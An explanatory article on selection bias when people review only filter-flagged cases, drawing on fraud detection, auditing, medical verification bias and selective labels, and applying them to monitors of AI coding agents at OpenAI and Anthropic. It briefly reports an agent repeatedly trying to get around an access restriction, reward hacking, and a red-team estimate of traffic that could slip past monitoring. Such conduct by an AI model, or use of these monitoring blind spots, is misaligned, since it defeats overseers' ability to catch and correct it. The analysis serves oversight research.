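# Selection bias when people review only the AI outputs a filter flags

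## How review by exception works and how its results are counted

In review by exception, people examine only the cases that an automated filter sends them. The filter may be a fixed rule, a numerical score or a machine-learning model. Banks use this method to look for card fraud, and auditors use it to check company ledgers. More recently, software companies have begun to supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) in much the same way. In all these settings, there are far more cases than anyone could read, and most are fine.

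Because the filter chooses which cases people review, the quality of those cases is no guide to the quality of the rest. Reviewers learn how often the filter is right when it flags a case, but not how many bad cases it misses. A team can judge every flagged case correctly and still not know whether the filter catches nine in ten bad cases or one in ten.

### The exception principle

Review by exception is older than the computer. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor called it the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1911), which he had first published as an engineering paper (Taylor, 1903). He described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials each one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor proposed that the manager receive only condensed reports comparing results with past figures, and that an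 assistant first go over even these and point out the unusually good and unusually bad exceptions. The manager could then see in a few minutes how the business was doing, he wrote, and use the time saved to consider broad policy and study the character and fitness of the important men under him.

The manager's attention is scarce in this scheme, and people still use review by exception for the same reason. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that when programmers use AI agents, approving every command keeps a person involved but becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or several run at once.

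In Taylor's version, the condensed reports covered every part of the business, so the manager still saw summary figures for work in which the assistant had found nothing to point out. Many later versions lack this safeguard, and a reviewer who receives a queue of alerts often sees no summary of the work outside it.

Taylor's exceptions were departures from past averages or set standards, which leaves open how large a departure must be to count. Seventy years later, Lewis (1976) complained in *Change Identification* that very little had been published on what exactly an exception is. He found this curious because nobody can manage by exception without a definition. He proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause" and devoted most of his article to what makes a change significant.

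Computers were by then taking over the job of Taylor's assistant. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces this development to the study of automated control in the mid-1970s. When software does the job, somebody has to write the definition of an exception as a rule or a threshold, and from then on an exception is, in practice, whatever crosses the threshold. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to confuse whether the filter flagged a case with whether the case is defective, even though a filter can flag a good case or pass a defective one. A case is defective if it contains whatever the review is supposed to catch, such as an error, a fraud or a harmful action.

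### From case to action

In a modern pipeline, a filter flags some cases and sends them to a queue, where a person gives a verdict that leads to action. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* sets out each step for card fraud, which makes it a good example.

In card fraud detection, simple blocking rules refuse some payments immediately, such as an internet purchase through an unsecured website. Payments that pass these rules go through, and the filter then gives each one a fraud score. Part of the score may come from hand-written rules, which might give 0.95 to a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the card's previous purchase. Part may come from a statistical model that estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system raises an alert if the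 score exceeds a threshold and adds the payment to a queue for a human analyst. The analyst calls the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. The bank blocks any card it suspects is compromised, and the analyst usually then checks that card's other recent payments.

According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may start to ignore alerts when too many turn out to be false. The model's designers therefore aim above all for precise alerts. This is sensible given the staffing, but a filter whose alerts are nearly always correct may still miss most frauds.

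A payment that scores below the threshold gets no phone call and no label. Shuster and colleagues add that real fraud systems routinely send analysts some randomly chosen payments, whatever their score. This random sample is an addition to review by exception, which in its pure form shows people only the flagged cases.

In auditing, the equivalent of the fraud queue is the exception report, a list of transactions that meet criteria set in advance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies, gave two examples when it amended its standards in June 2024: all transactions in an account above a certain amount, and all transactions processed by a certain individual. Auditors who use software to pick out such items must investigate whether the items indicate misstatements or weak controls. The amended rules apply to fiscal years beginning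 on or after December 15, 2025.

For AI agents, each case is an action the agent is about to take. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks actions that could do harm and stops the risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. A person therefore sees only some of the actions this filter flags, unlike in a fraud queue, where people review the flagged cases.

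The classifier also contains a small review by exception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through only the actions that the first stage flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage removes most false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through, because that action never reaches it. A human who reviews only flagged items has the same limitation.

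### Four cells, two of them empty

Two yes-or-no facts about each case, flagged or unflagged and defective or sound, give four possible combinations. An invented example makes the counting concrete. A company runs an AI system that produces 1,000,000 outputs a month. An automated filter scans all of them and flags 20,000. Reviewers examine all 20,000 and find 5,000 defective. No person ever sees the other 980,000. (In the usual terms, filter coverage, the share of cases that the filter scans, is 100%, and human coverage, the share that a person examines, is 2%.)

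| | Defective | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | a = 5,000 | b = 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Unflagged | c = ? | d = ? | 980,000 |
| All outputs | ? | ? | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers' verdicts fill the top row. For the bottom row, the company knows the total by subtraction, but not how many of those outputs are defective and how many are sound. This is why there are question marks at the foot of the table.

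People who judge filters use five measures, all of them ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are defective | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | unknown |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are defective | a / (a + b) | 25% |
| Recall | share of all defective cases that are flagged | a / (a + c) | unknown |
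| Miss rate | share of all defective cases that are not flagged | c / (a + c) | unknown |
| Unflagged defect rate | share of unflagged cases that are defective | c / (c + d) | unknown |

The names of these measures vary by field. Doctors call recall "sensitivity," and engineers often call the miss rate the "false-negative rate." Lawyers call the unflagged defect rate the "elusion rate," and statisticians call it the "false omission rate."

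Precision is the only one of the five that the company can calculate, because it uses the top row alone. The other four all contain c, the number of defective outputs that the filter passed. Since c and d must add up to 980,000, knowing c would also give d and every other missing value in both tables.

If c, the number of defective outputs the filter didn't flag, is unknown, recall could be anywhere from about 0.5%, if every unflagged output were defective, to 100%, if none were. Neither extreme is believable, but less extreme values of c still give very different results. If 500 defective outputs slipped through, recall is 5,000 out of 5,500, or 91%, and the filter looks excellent. If 9,800 slipped through, recall is 5,000 out of 14,800, or 34%, and the filter misses about two defects in three. In both cases, the reviewers read 20,000 outputs that month and find 5,000 of them defective,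 so precision is 25%.

The case with 9,800 misses also shows why it helps to keep the miss rate separate from the unflagged defect rate. Both rates have c as the numerator, but the 9,800 misses are 66% of all defective outputs and only 1% of the 980,000 unflagged ones. Unflagged outputs vastly outnumber defective ones, so even a small defect rate among them means many misses. The filter catches only a third of the defects, but a manager who hears that 99% of the outputs it passed were sound could easily conclude that it catches nearly all of them.

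Medical studies have the same missing data when they check the truth mainly for people who test positive. The resulting error in accuracy estimates is called verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical example of 82 patients who each have a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Only the 61 patients with at least one positive scan get a biopsy, which determines whether they have the disease. Nobody knows how many of the 21 patients with two negative scans have cancer, so nobody can estimate what share of the 82 have it or what share of the cancers the scans detected.

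### Two other problems with human review

Real reviewers make mistakes, although this section has so far assumed that they don't. Inattention is probably a more familiar worry about human review than selection bias. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Attention also declined during sessions, with testers stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, which blocked 89% of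 the same commands, and the testers were working in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk. Developers on real projects may well be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful to bring the refusal rate up to an acceptable level.

This kind of carelessness makes the counts in the top row of the table wrong. Suppose the reviewers in the running example recognise only half of the defective outputs in their queue and never mark a sound one as defective. Then the queue held 10,000 defects, not the 5,000 they recorded, and the filter's true precision is 50%. Better training, shorter shifts or a second reader could correct this error, but would provide no information about c, because the defective outputs in that cell never reached a reviewer.

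The other problem is deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods took air traffic controllers through simulated incidents under proposed rules that let aircraft choose their own routes. They found that stepping in early was hard to justify and carry out, while stepping in late left little time to resolve the trouble. The controllers could already see the aircraft on radar, so this difficulty would remain even if a filter never missed a case.

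## What a coverage figure counts

A company that reviews by exception often reports its thoroughness as a single coverage figure, but "coverage" can mean at least four different shares. The invented company in the previous section has a filter that scans 1,000,000 AI outputs a month and flags 20,000 for people to read. Three of its four shares are 100%, 100% and 2%. It can't calculate the fourth, the share of defective outputs that the review catches, which is probably the one its customers care about.

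### Four shares with the same name

| Meaning of "coverage" | Name | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all cases that the filter scans | Filter coverage | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 100% |
| Share of flagged cases that a person reviews | Queue coverage | 20,000 / 20,000 = 100% |
| Share of all cases that a person examines | Human coverage | 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2% |
| Share of defective cases that the review catches | Recall | 5,000 / (5,000 + c), unknown |

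Recall is the share of defective outputs that the filter flags. Reviewers catch that same share only if they read every flagged output and recognise every defective one.

Filter coverage, queue coverage and human coverage measure how much work the software and the staff did. The company can calculate all three from its logs without knowing whether any output was defective, so they don't determine recall. Suppose one filter flags every fiftieth output, whatever is in it, and another flags every defective output, plus enough sound ones to bring the queue up to 20,000. If reviewers read both queues in full, both filters have 100% filter coverage, 100% queue coverage and 2% human coverage, but the first catches about 2% of the defects and the second catches all of them.

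Human coverage does have a use here. With a filter that picks cases blindly, recall is about equal to human coverage, so human coverage is the score that any useful filter has to beat. The size of the margin follows from the definitions. If reviewers read everything the filter flags, then

recall / human coverage = precision / prevalence

In the running example, the filter would be respectable with either 500 or 9,800 misses. With 500, prevalence is 0.55% and the filter does about 45 times better than random selection. With 9,800, prevalence is 1.48% and it does about 17 times better.

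### Testing every transaction in an audit

Audit regulators have specified what auditors may conclude from different ways of selecting items to examine, so auditing is a good example of how the four shares can differ.

An auditor has to give an opinion on accounts that may rest on millions of transactions. Traditionally, auditors check a sample against invoices and contracts, then use the errors they find to estimate how much is wrong in the whole. Software has also made full-population testing practical. The auditor obtains a complete file of the client's transactions, writes rules for what is acceptable, and tests every transaction against them. A common rule for purchases compares each supplier's invoice with the original order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Invoices that agree with both records pass. The others go into an exception report, and staff find out why each one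 failed. Usually nobody reviews the invoices that passed.

Auditors have good reason to like software that checks every payment. Suppose a client made 1,000,000 payments in a year, and 50 of them were accidental repeats of earlier payments. An auditor who draws 60 payments at random has about a 0.3% chance of picking even one of the repeats, and would then struggle to recognise it without seeing the other payment. If the details match, software that compares every payment with every other one will find all 50, far more than any sample the auditor could afford to check would reveal.

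The US standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, allows the method. Under the standard, auditors can choose what to test by selecting all items, selecting specific items, or drawing an audit sample. Its examples of when an auditor might select all items include a procedure that "can be automated effectively and applied to the entire population".

Full-population testing works so well on repeated payments because the rule checks for nearly the same thing that defines the defect. A payment is almost certainly a repeat if it matches an earlier one in supplier, invoice number and amount, and it isn't a repeat if it matches nothing. The software can therefore classify every payment, leaving staff with only minor follow-up work.

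The software can't test directly for payments to a fictitious supplier, because no field in the ledger records that a supplier doesn't exist. The auditor can only write rules for signs of one, such as an address that matches an employee's, and then look into whatever the rules flag. If a fictitious supplier shows none of the signs, all its invoices pass. One run of the software can therefore be a complete test for repeated payments and a review by exception for fictitious suppliers. An auditor who reports testing 100% of payments is right about repeated payments, but for fictitious suppliers the 100% is only the filter coverage.

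### What the standards allow an auditor to conclude

The PCAOB's rules reflect this difference. An auditor who picks items because they are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, or who takes every item above a certain amount, is selecting specific items. Under the PCAOB standard, this isn't audit sampling, and the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, has the same rule, and its guidance adds that examining specific items gives the auditor no evidence about the rest of the population.

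The running example shows why such a rule exists. A quarter of the flagged outputs are defective, and projecting that rate to all 1,000,000 outputs would give 250,000 defects. Few people would make that mistake, since everyone knows the filter was designed to pick out likely defects. The rule also excludes concluding that a ledger is clean because staff found an innocent explanation for every item on an exception report. This opposite mistake is more tempting, but it too projects from specific items to the whole.

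In audit sampling, the auditor instead tests some of the items to learn about all of them, and so chooses items that should be representative. Under both sets of standards, the auditor then projects the errors in the sample to the population. This carries sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the population in some way that matters, which grows as the sample shrinks. A few hundred payments drawn at random are evidence about the whole ledger in a way that 20,000 exceptions are not, but they are weak evidence about anything rare, as the repeated payments show.

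The PCAOB allows auditors to combine methods, so an auditor can investigate every exception and also sample the transactions that passed.

Testing every item removes sampling risk but not what *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, calls "nonsampling risk". An auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and "still fail to detect a material misstatement", meaning an error large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. The procedure may be wrong for the purpose, or the auditor may see an error and not recognise it. Under *AS 1105*, more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality, so applying a weak rule to more transactions doesn't correct its weakness.

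AS 2315 illustrates the risk with receivables, the amounts that customers owe a company. An auditor could ask every customer on the company's list whether the recorded debt is correct. That would cover 100% of the list, but it can't be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. An unrecorded transaction is missing from both the cases scanned and the total, so the percentage stays at 100. Auditors who use a client's data therefore have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the client's own controls over its accuracy and completeness. Filter coverage figures in any other field need the same check.

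Auditors can also measure coverage in money. They may examine every item above a certain amount because a few large items make up most of an account's value. If 2% of an account's invoices make up 70% of its value, an auditor who reads only those could correctly report coverage of either 2% or 70%. Reading only the large items makes sense when the auditor is worried that the company has overstated what it owns. It works badly for invoices that the company recorded at far below their true value, because these fall under the cut-off and the auditor never reads them.

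The PCAOB (2024) changed AS 1105 and a companion standard to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic records. According to the Federal Register notice, the changes don't address matters specific to AI. They include a duty to investigate flagged items and a rule that an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of them. In full-population testing, an auditor may scan a ledger to find out where the risks lie, to test the transactions themselves, or to do both. On a natural reading of the rule, a scan used for both purposes counts as a test of the transactions only if it would have been an adequate test on its own. For a company that follows the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules.

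### When the queue is too long

Software can flag outputs much faster than people can investigate them. At ten minutes each, the 20,000 flagged outputs in the running example would take more than 3,300 hours a month, the full-time work of about twenty people.

The same trouble has appeared in tests of AI models as reviewers of other AI systems' logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, which is better than in the running example, and the concern was still that human reviewers would drown in false alarms at scale. (This is a news site's summary of the study, so the figures deserve some caution.)

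A team whose queue is too long can review only part of it or raise the threshold so that the filter flags fewer outputs. Suppose the invented company has time to review only 5,000 outputs a month. If reviewers draw them at random from the queue, they find about 1,250 defects, and queue coverage falls to 25%. If the company instead raises the threshold until the filter flags only 5,000 outputs, of which 3,000 are defective, reviewers find more than twice as many defects in the same time, and queue coverage stays at 100%.

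Raising the threshold is clearly the better choice. But recall is two-fifths lower than when reviewers read all 20,000, because 2,000 defects that the filter used to flag now pass. The fall is two-fifths whatever recall was originally, provided the total number of defects hasn't changed. The company's monthly report would give little sign of the loss. Filter coverage and queue coverage are both still 100%, and precision has risen from 25% to 60%. Human coverage has dropped from 2% to 0.5%, but the report may not include it. Reviewers now find 3,000 defects a month instead of 5,000, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the AI system has improved.

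### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses AI agents for its own programming work and monitors them with another AI model. It is one of the few companies to have published figures on this kind of monitoring. Tarre (2026) reported the figures in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads an agent's whole session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes it gives the session a category and severity level, and it sends suspicious cases to people.

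In five months the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in a session). It did not cover a small share of the traffic, less than 0.1%, mostly in custom-built or local setups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues hidden aims of its own.

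Filter coverage was therefore above 99.9%. Tarre gives no figure for human coverage, but we can estimate an upper limit. If "tens of millions" means as few as 10 million, and people read the roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate alerts, then people reviewed about one trajectory in 10,000, or 0.01%, which is 1/200 of the 2% in the running example. With 50 million trajectories, it would be one in 50,000. These estimates assume that each conversation counts as one trajectory and that reviewers read nothing below moderate severity.

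Low human coverage means that almost everything anyone knows about the agents' conduct comes from the monitor's verdicts. This isn't a fault in itself, since nobody could read tens of millions of agent sessions. The engineers who set the agents to work also see some of what they do.

If about 0.1% of traffic went unscanned throughout the five months, that was at least 10,000 trajectories, ten times as many as people reviewed. Custom-built setups may also differ from the standard ones in ways that matter for safety, so the unscanned traffic could account for a larger or smaller share of risky conduct than of total traffic.

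### What "none" can mean

The monitor gave no real conversation its highest severity rating, which is limited good news. How far this shows that no conduct that severe occurred depends on how often the monitor gives that rating to conduct that deserves it.

If a monitor raises a top alert for 90% of events of a certain kind, the chance that it raises none for two such events is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The absence of top alerts would then be strong evidence that at most one such event occurred. If the monitor recognises only 10% of such events, ten of them would all pass without a top alert about 35% of the time, and it would take 29 to bring that chance below 5%. These calculations also assume that the monitor misses each event independently, which makes the absence of alerts look like stronger evidence than it is, because a monitor that overlooks one kind of conduct will probably overlook it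 every time.

OpenAI has some protection against this, because people also reviewed the cases the monitor rated as moderate and could correct the rating if a case was serious. That review would not catch serious cases the monitor rated lower. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in ordinary traffic. Without that rate, a count of "none" puts no useful limit on the number of serious events.

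OpenAI did compare the monitor with one outside source of information. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as incidents they hadn't reported. Critics have replied that this agreement shows little if employees notice only obvious cases, because a monitor that caught every obvious case and no subtle ones would also match their reports perfectly. This seems right. The additional incidents show that the monitor catches more than employees do, but not how many incidents both miss.

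When a reader objected that a scheming model might not report on itself, a member of the OpenAI team that built the monitoring replied that several models, including older ones, monitor each trajectory. This should lower the risk that one model's blind spot determines what gets flagged, though models from the same company may well share blind spots. OpenAI also argues that showing people only the suspicious cases limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. This is a real benefit, and anyone who wants reviewers to read unflagged sessions too has to weigh it.

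The flagged cases were also useful individually. In one, an agent kept trying to get around an access restriction, and OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI reworded them, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. Review by exception suits this work because a team can find and fix the cause of one bad case without knowing how many others there were.

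### Later figures and a different base

The 99.9% in March was a share of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Two outside researchers have since estimated filter coverage on a wider base. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks at the company, one for METR and the other for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They studied the system as it stood on July 21, 2026. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimates that between 75% and 94% of traffic was eligible for monitoring for agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2% for the company's internal Codex coding agents.

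These figures are compatible with the one from March, because they all describe a later date and the lower range covers more than coding agents. But they show how much a coverage figure depends on its denominator. Anyone who took the "99.9%" reported in March to cover everything OpenAI's agents did would have been wrong, possibly by a wide margin. "Eligible" traffic is also only what the system was set up to read, not necessarily what it scanned, so these estimates are best taken as upper limits on filter coverage.

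OpenAI has since widened the base. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model trains by trial and error, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It describes four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

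When one of these layers decides what the next one sees, a harmful action it misses never reaches the next layer. This can happen at the first stage of Claude Code's classifier. A filter coverage figure doesn't count these misses.

### What else a company could publish

Critics of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting have concluded that outsiders can't judge from it how well the companies' monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag these records, but not how often the flagged ones reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged records before a reviewer sees them.

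The critics ask companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. They also want to know what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. They ask companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the results mean little otherwise.

Most of these figures belong to one chain, and an invented example shows why each link matters. Suppose 99.9% of harmful actions occur in traffic that a monitor scans. The monitor flags 90% of those, later filters pass on 80% of what it flagged, and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful cases that reach them. The share caught is

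0.999 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.65

so the company misses about a third of the harmful actions with filter coverage of 99.9%. Closing the last 0.1% gap would raise the share caught by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Getting the later filters to pass on 90% instead of 80% would raise it by eight points. A company that publishes only its filter coverage has published the link that, in this example, matters least.

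Time to detection also matters, because two systems with equal recall could allow very different amounts of harm. In March, OpenAI's monitor read sessions after they had ended, so it could detect a harmful action but not prevent it. A classifier that checks each action in advance, like the one in Claude Code, can stop the action.

These disclosures would be a clear improvement, and companies could make most of them with tests they already run. But none of the proposals would have a person read ordinary sessions that the monitor passed. Every detection figure in the list comes from constructed attacks, which is why the critics insist on realism. OpenAI's October account does list audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring, alongside red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such audits could supply the missing number if the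 auditors draw sessions at random from everything the monitor read. If they start from sessions that already look suspicious, the audits have the same limits as an exception report.

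## Why flagged cases cannot stand for unflagged ones

A useful filter flags cases that look worse than the others, so flagged cases should have a higher defect rate than unflagged ones. Most biased samples are accidental, but a filter is meant to produce this difference. A company therefore can't remove it by buying a better filter, which should make the difference bigger.

In the running example, reviewers find that 25% of flagged outputs are defective. If the filter works, the defect rate among the 980,000 unflagged outputs is well below 25%. The filter's recall depends on that lower rate, which reviewers can't estimate from the flagged outputs alone.

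### The missing term

The number of missed defects is the number of unflagged cases multiplied by their defect rate. If reviewers read every flagged case and judge it correctly, then

recall = confirmed defects / (confirmed defects + unflagged cases × unflagged defect rate)

Only the unflagged defect rate is unknown, and modest changes in it have large effects.

| Unflagged defect rate | Missed defects | All defects | Recall |
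| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 980 | 5,980 | 84% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 14,800 | 34% |
| 5% | 49,000 | 54,000 | 9% |

In all three scenarios, reviewers read the same 20,000 outputs, reach the same verdicts and write the same monthly report. If 1,000 sound outputs below the threshold were replaced with 1,000 defective ones that got the same scores, recall would fall, but no output would enter or leave the queue, so nothing in the reviewers' records would change. After a year, the company would have 240,000 verdicts and a very exact figure for precision, but it still couldn't tell which row of the table was correct.

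The company can claim 90% recall only if at most 0.057% of unflagged outputs, or about one in 1,760, are defective.

Recall can't be estimated from the reviewed cases alone. Reviewers see only flagged outputs, so the filter flagged all 5,000 of the defects they found, and the calculation gives a recall of 100%. It would give the same result for a filter that flagged outputs at random.

Counting every unflagged output as sound also makes the filter appear to catch 100% of defects. This mistake is easy to make without noticing, for instance in a database where the "defective" field defaults to "no". It also makes the filter look better than dropping the unflagged outputs does. If the company drops them, the filter appears to have flagged every sound output as well, which at least looks odd. If it counts them as sound, the filter appears to catch every defect while leaving 98.5% of sound outputs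 unflagged.

### How much the data rule out

Econometricians have a cautious method for missing data of this kind, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Instead of guessing the missing values, they calculate the answer under the lowest and the highest values that the data allow. For the share of all outputs that are defective, the calculation is

prevalence = 2% × 25% + 98% × unflagged defect rate

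The defect rate among unflagged outputs can be anything from 0 to 100%, so overall prevalence lies between 0.5% and 98.5%. That range is 98 percentage points wide because nobody reviewed 98% of the outputs.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a general version of the problem in which the unseen cases differ in their recorded features. Without assumptions about how people selected the cases, the rate for each kind of unseen case could separately be anything from 0 to 100% and still fit the data. A larger dataset doesn't narrow the range. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, with more data, the error rate measured on the checked cases approaches the true rate for cases of that sort, which generally isn't the rate for the whole population.

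It is implausible that 98.5% of the outputs are defective, but ruling out high values requires an assumption, and the easy assumptions help very little. If the company assumes only that its filter does no worse than chance, then at most 25% of unflagged outputs are defective. Recall is then at least 2%, which is no higher than the share of outputs that people review.

The scores allow a slightly stronger assumption. Among the 5,000 flagged outputs with the highest scores, 60% are defective, and among the other 15,000 flagged outputs, about 13% are. If the rate keeps falling as scores drop below the threshold, the unflagged defect rate is at most 13%, and recall is at least 3.7%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but even if both hold, the filter could miss 96% of all defects.

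An analyst could fit a curve to the defect rate at each score and extend it below the threshold. This gives a precise-looking estimate for the unflagged cases, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape at scores where nobody has reviewed any outputs. The curve also describes the kinds of defect that the filter recognises. If the filter doesn't recognise a kind of defect, it may give those cases low scores every time, and no trend among the flagged cases would reveal them.

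In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) calculate bounds on an algorithm's performance under explicit limits on how selection worked. This seems the most honest way to use an assumption, because readers who reject the limits can substitute their own and see how the bounds change.

### Verification bias in medicine

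Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about verification bias in medical research in 1978, and Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983 and proposed a correction. The definitive test for a disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors have good reason not to give it to everyone. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, gives the example of mammography, where women usually go on to a pathology test only if their result is suspicious. Leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity (the medical name for recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) look too low.

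Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the size of the error with a hypothetical screening programme in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 agree to a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

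But three-quarters of the abnormal group had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of the normal group. If the untested people in each group have cancer at the same rate as the tested ones, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group. The scan's sensitivity then falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and its specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The 57% is uncertain because it rests on just five cancers. If nobody with a normal scan had agreed to a biopsy, the uncorrected sensitivity would have been 100%, as in the running example.

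Prostate cancer screening is the standard real example. Doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and recommend a biopsy only above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* used a threshold of 3 and noted that its sensitivity estimates would be higher than the true values, because men with lower readings had no biopsy. In an earlier trial it cited, doctors also biopsied men with low readings and found cancer in 17% of those below 3.

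The 17% figure limits the share of cancers the test can catch. Suppose one man in ten is above the threshold and the 17% applies to the rest. Of 1,000 men, about 153 have cancer and a low reading. Even if all 100 men with high readings have cancer, the test catches 100 of 253 cancers, or 40%. Recall also depends on which defects are counted. Some of the missed cancers would never have harmed anyone, so a doctor who cares only about dangerous cancers needs a separate count.

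Systematic reviews, which collect and grade all the studies of a test, give some idea of how common the problem is. In *O6-Methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase protein expression by immunohistochemistry in brain and non-brain systemic tumours*, a review of a laboratory test on tumours, about two-thirds of the studies had not clearly avoided verification bias. By contrast, in *Rapid Antigen Group A Streptococcus Test to Diagnose Pharyngitis*, a review of a quick test for strep throat, 48 of 59 studies had avoided it. A throat swab is cheap and harmless enough to take from everyone, which probably helps.

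These counts may exaggerate the harm. *Screening for Depression in the General Population* marked down half of its studies (14) for incomplete verification. But in eight of those 14, researchers gave the full assessment to everyone above the questionnaire's cut-off and a random share of everyone below it, then weighted the results to account for the sampling, which dealt with the bias despite the missing data.

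Researchers still rely on assumptions when they lack biopsies. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, a recent study of prostate scans, counted low-risk men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer, because doctors often don't take biopsies from such men. It then repeated the analysis on only the 1,392 men who had a biopsy. Both methods are likely to overstate sensitivity, because neither counts significant cancers in the men without biopsies. Similar results from the two would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

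### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for this same problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The missing outcomes are therefore those of people the judges thought risky, whereas in exception-based review they are those of cases the filter classified as safe.

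According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is for already selected people with certain features. But its users want to know how likely the outcome is for anyone with those features.

Selective labels also limit which systems a company can compare. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a small-loans company that wanted to test an AI system against its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan the AI would have refused, but there were no records for loans the officers had refused and the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

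Filters have the same one-sided limit. The invented company can calculate from its queue alone what share of its recall it would lose by raising the threshold. It can't calculate how much it would gain by lowering the threshold, because it has no verdicts on outputs that score below the current one. Tests that rely on the queue can therefore support flagging fewer outputs, but never flagging more.

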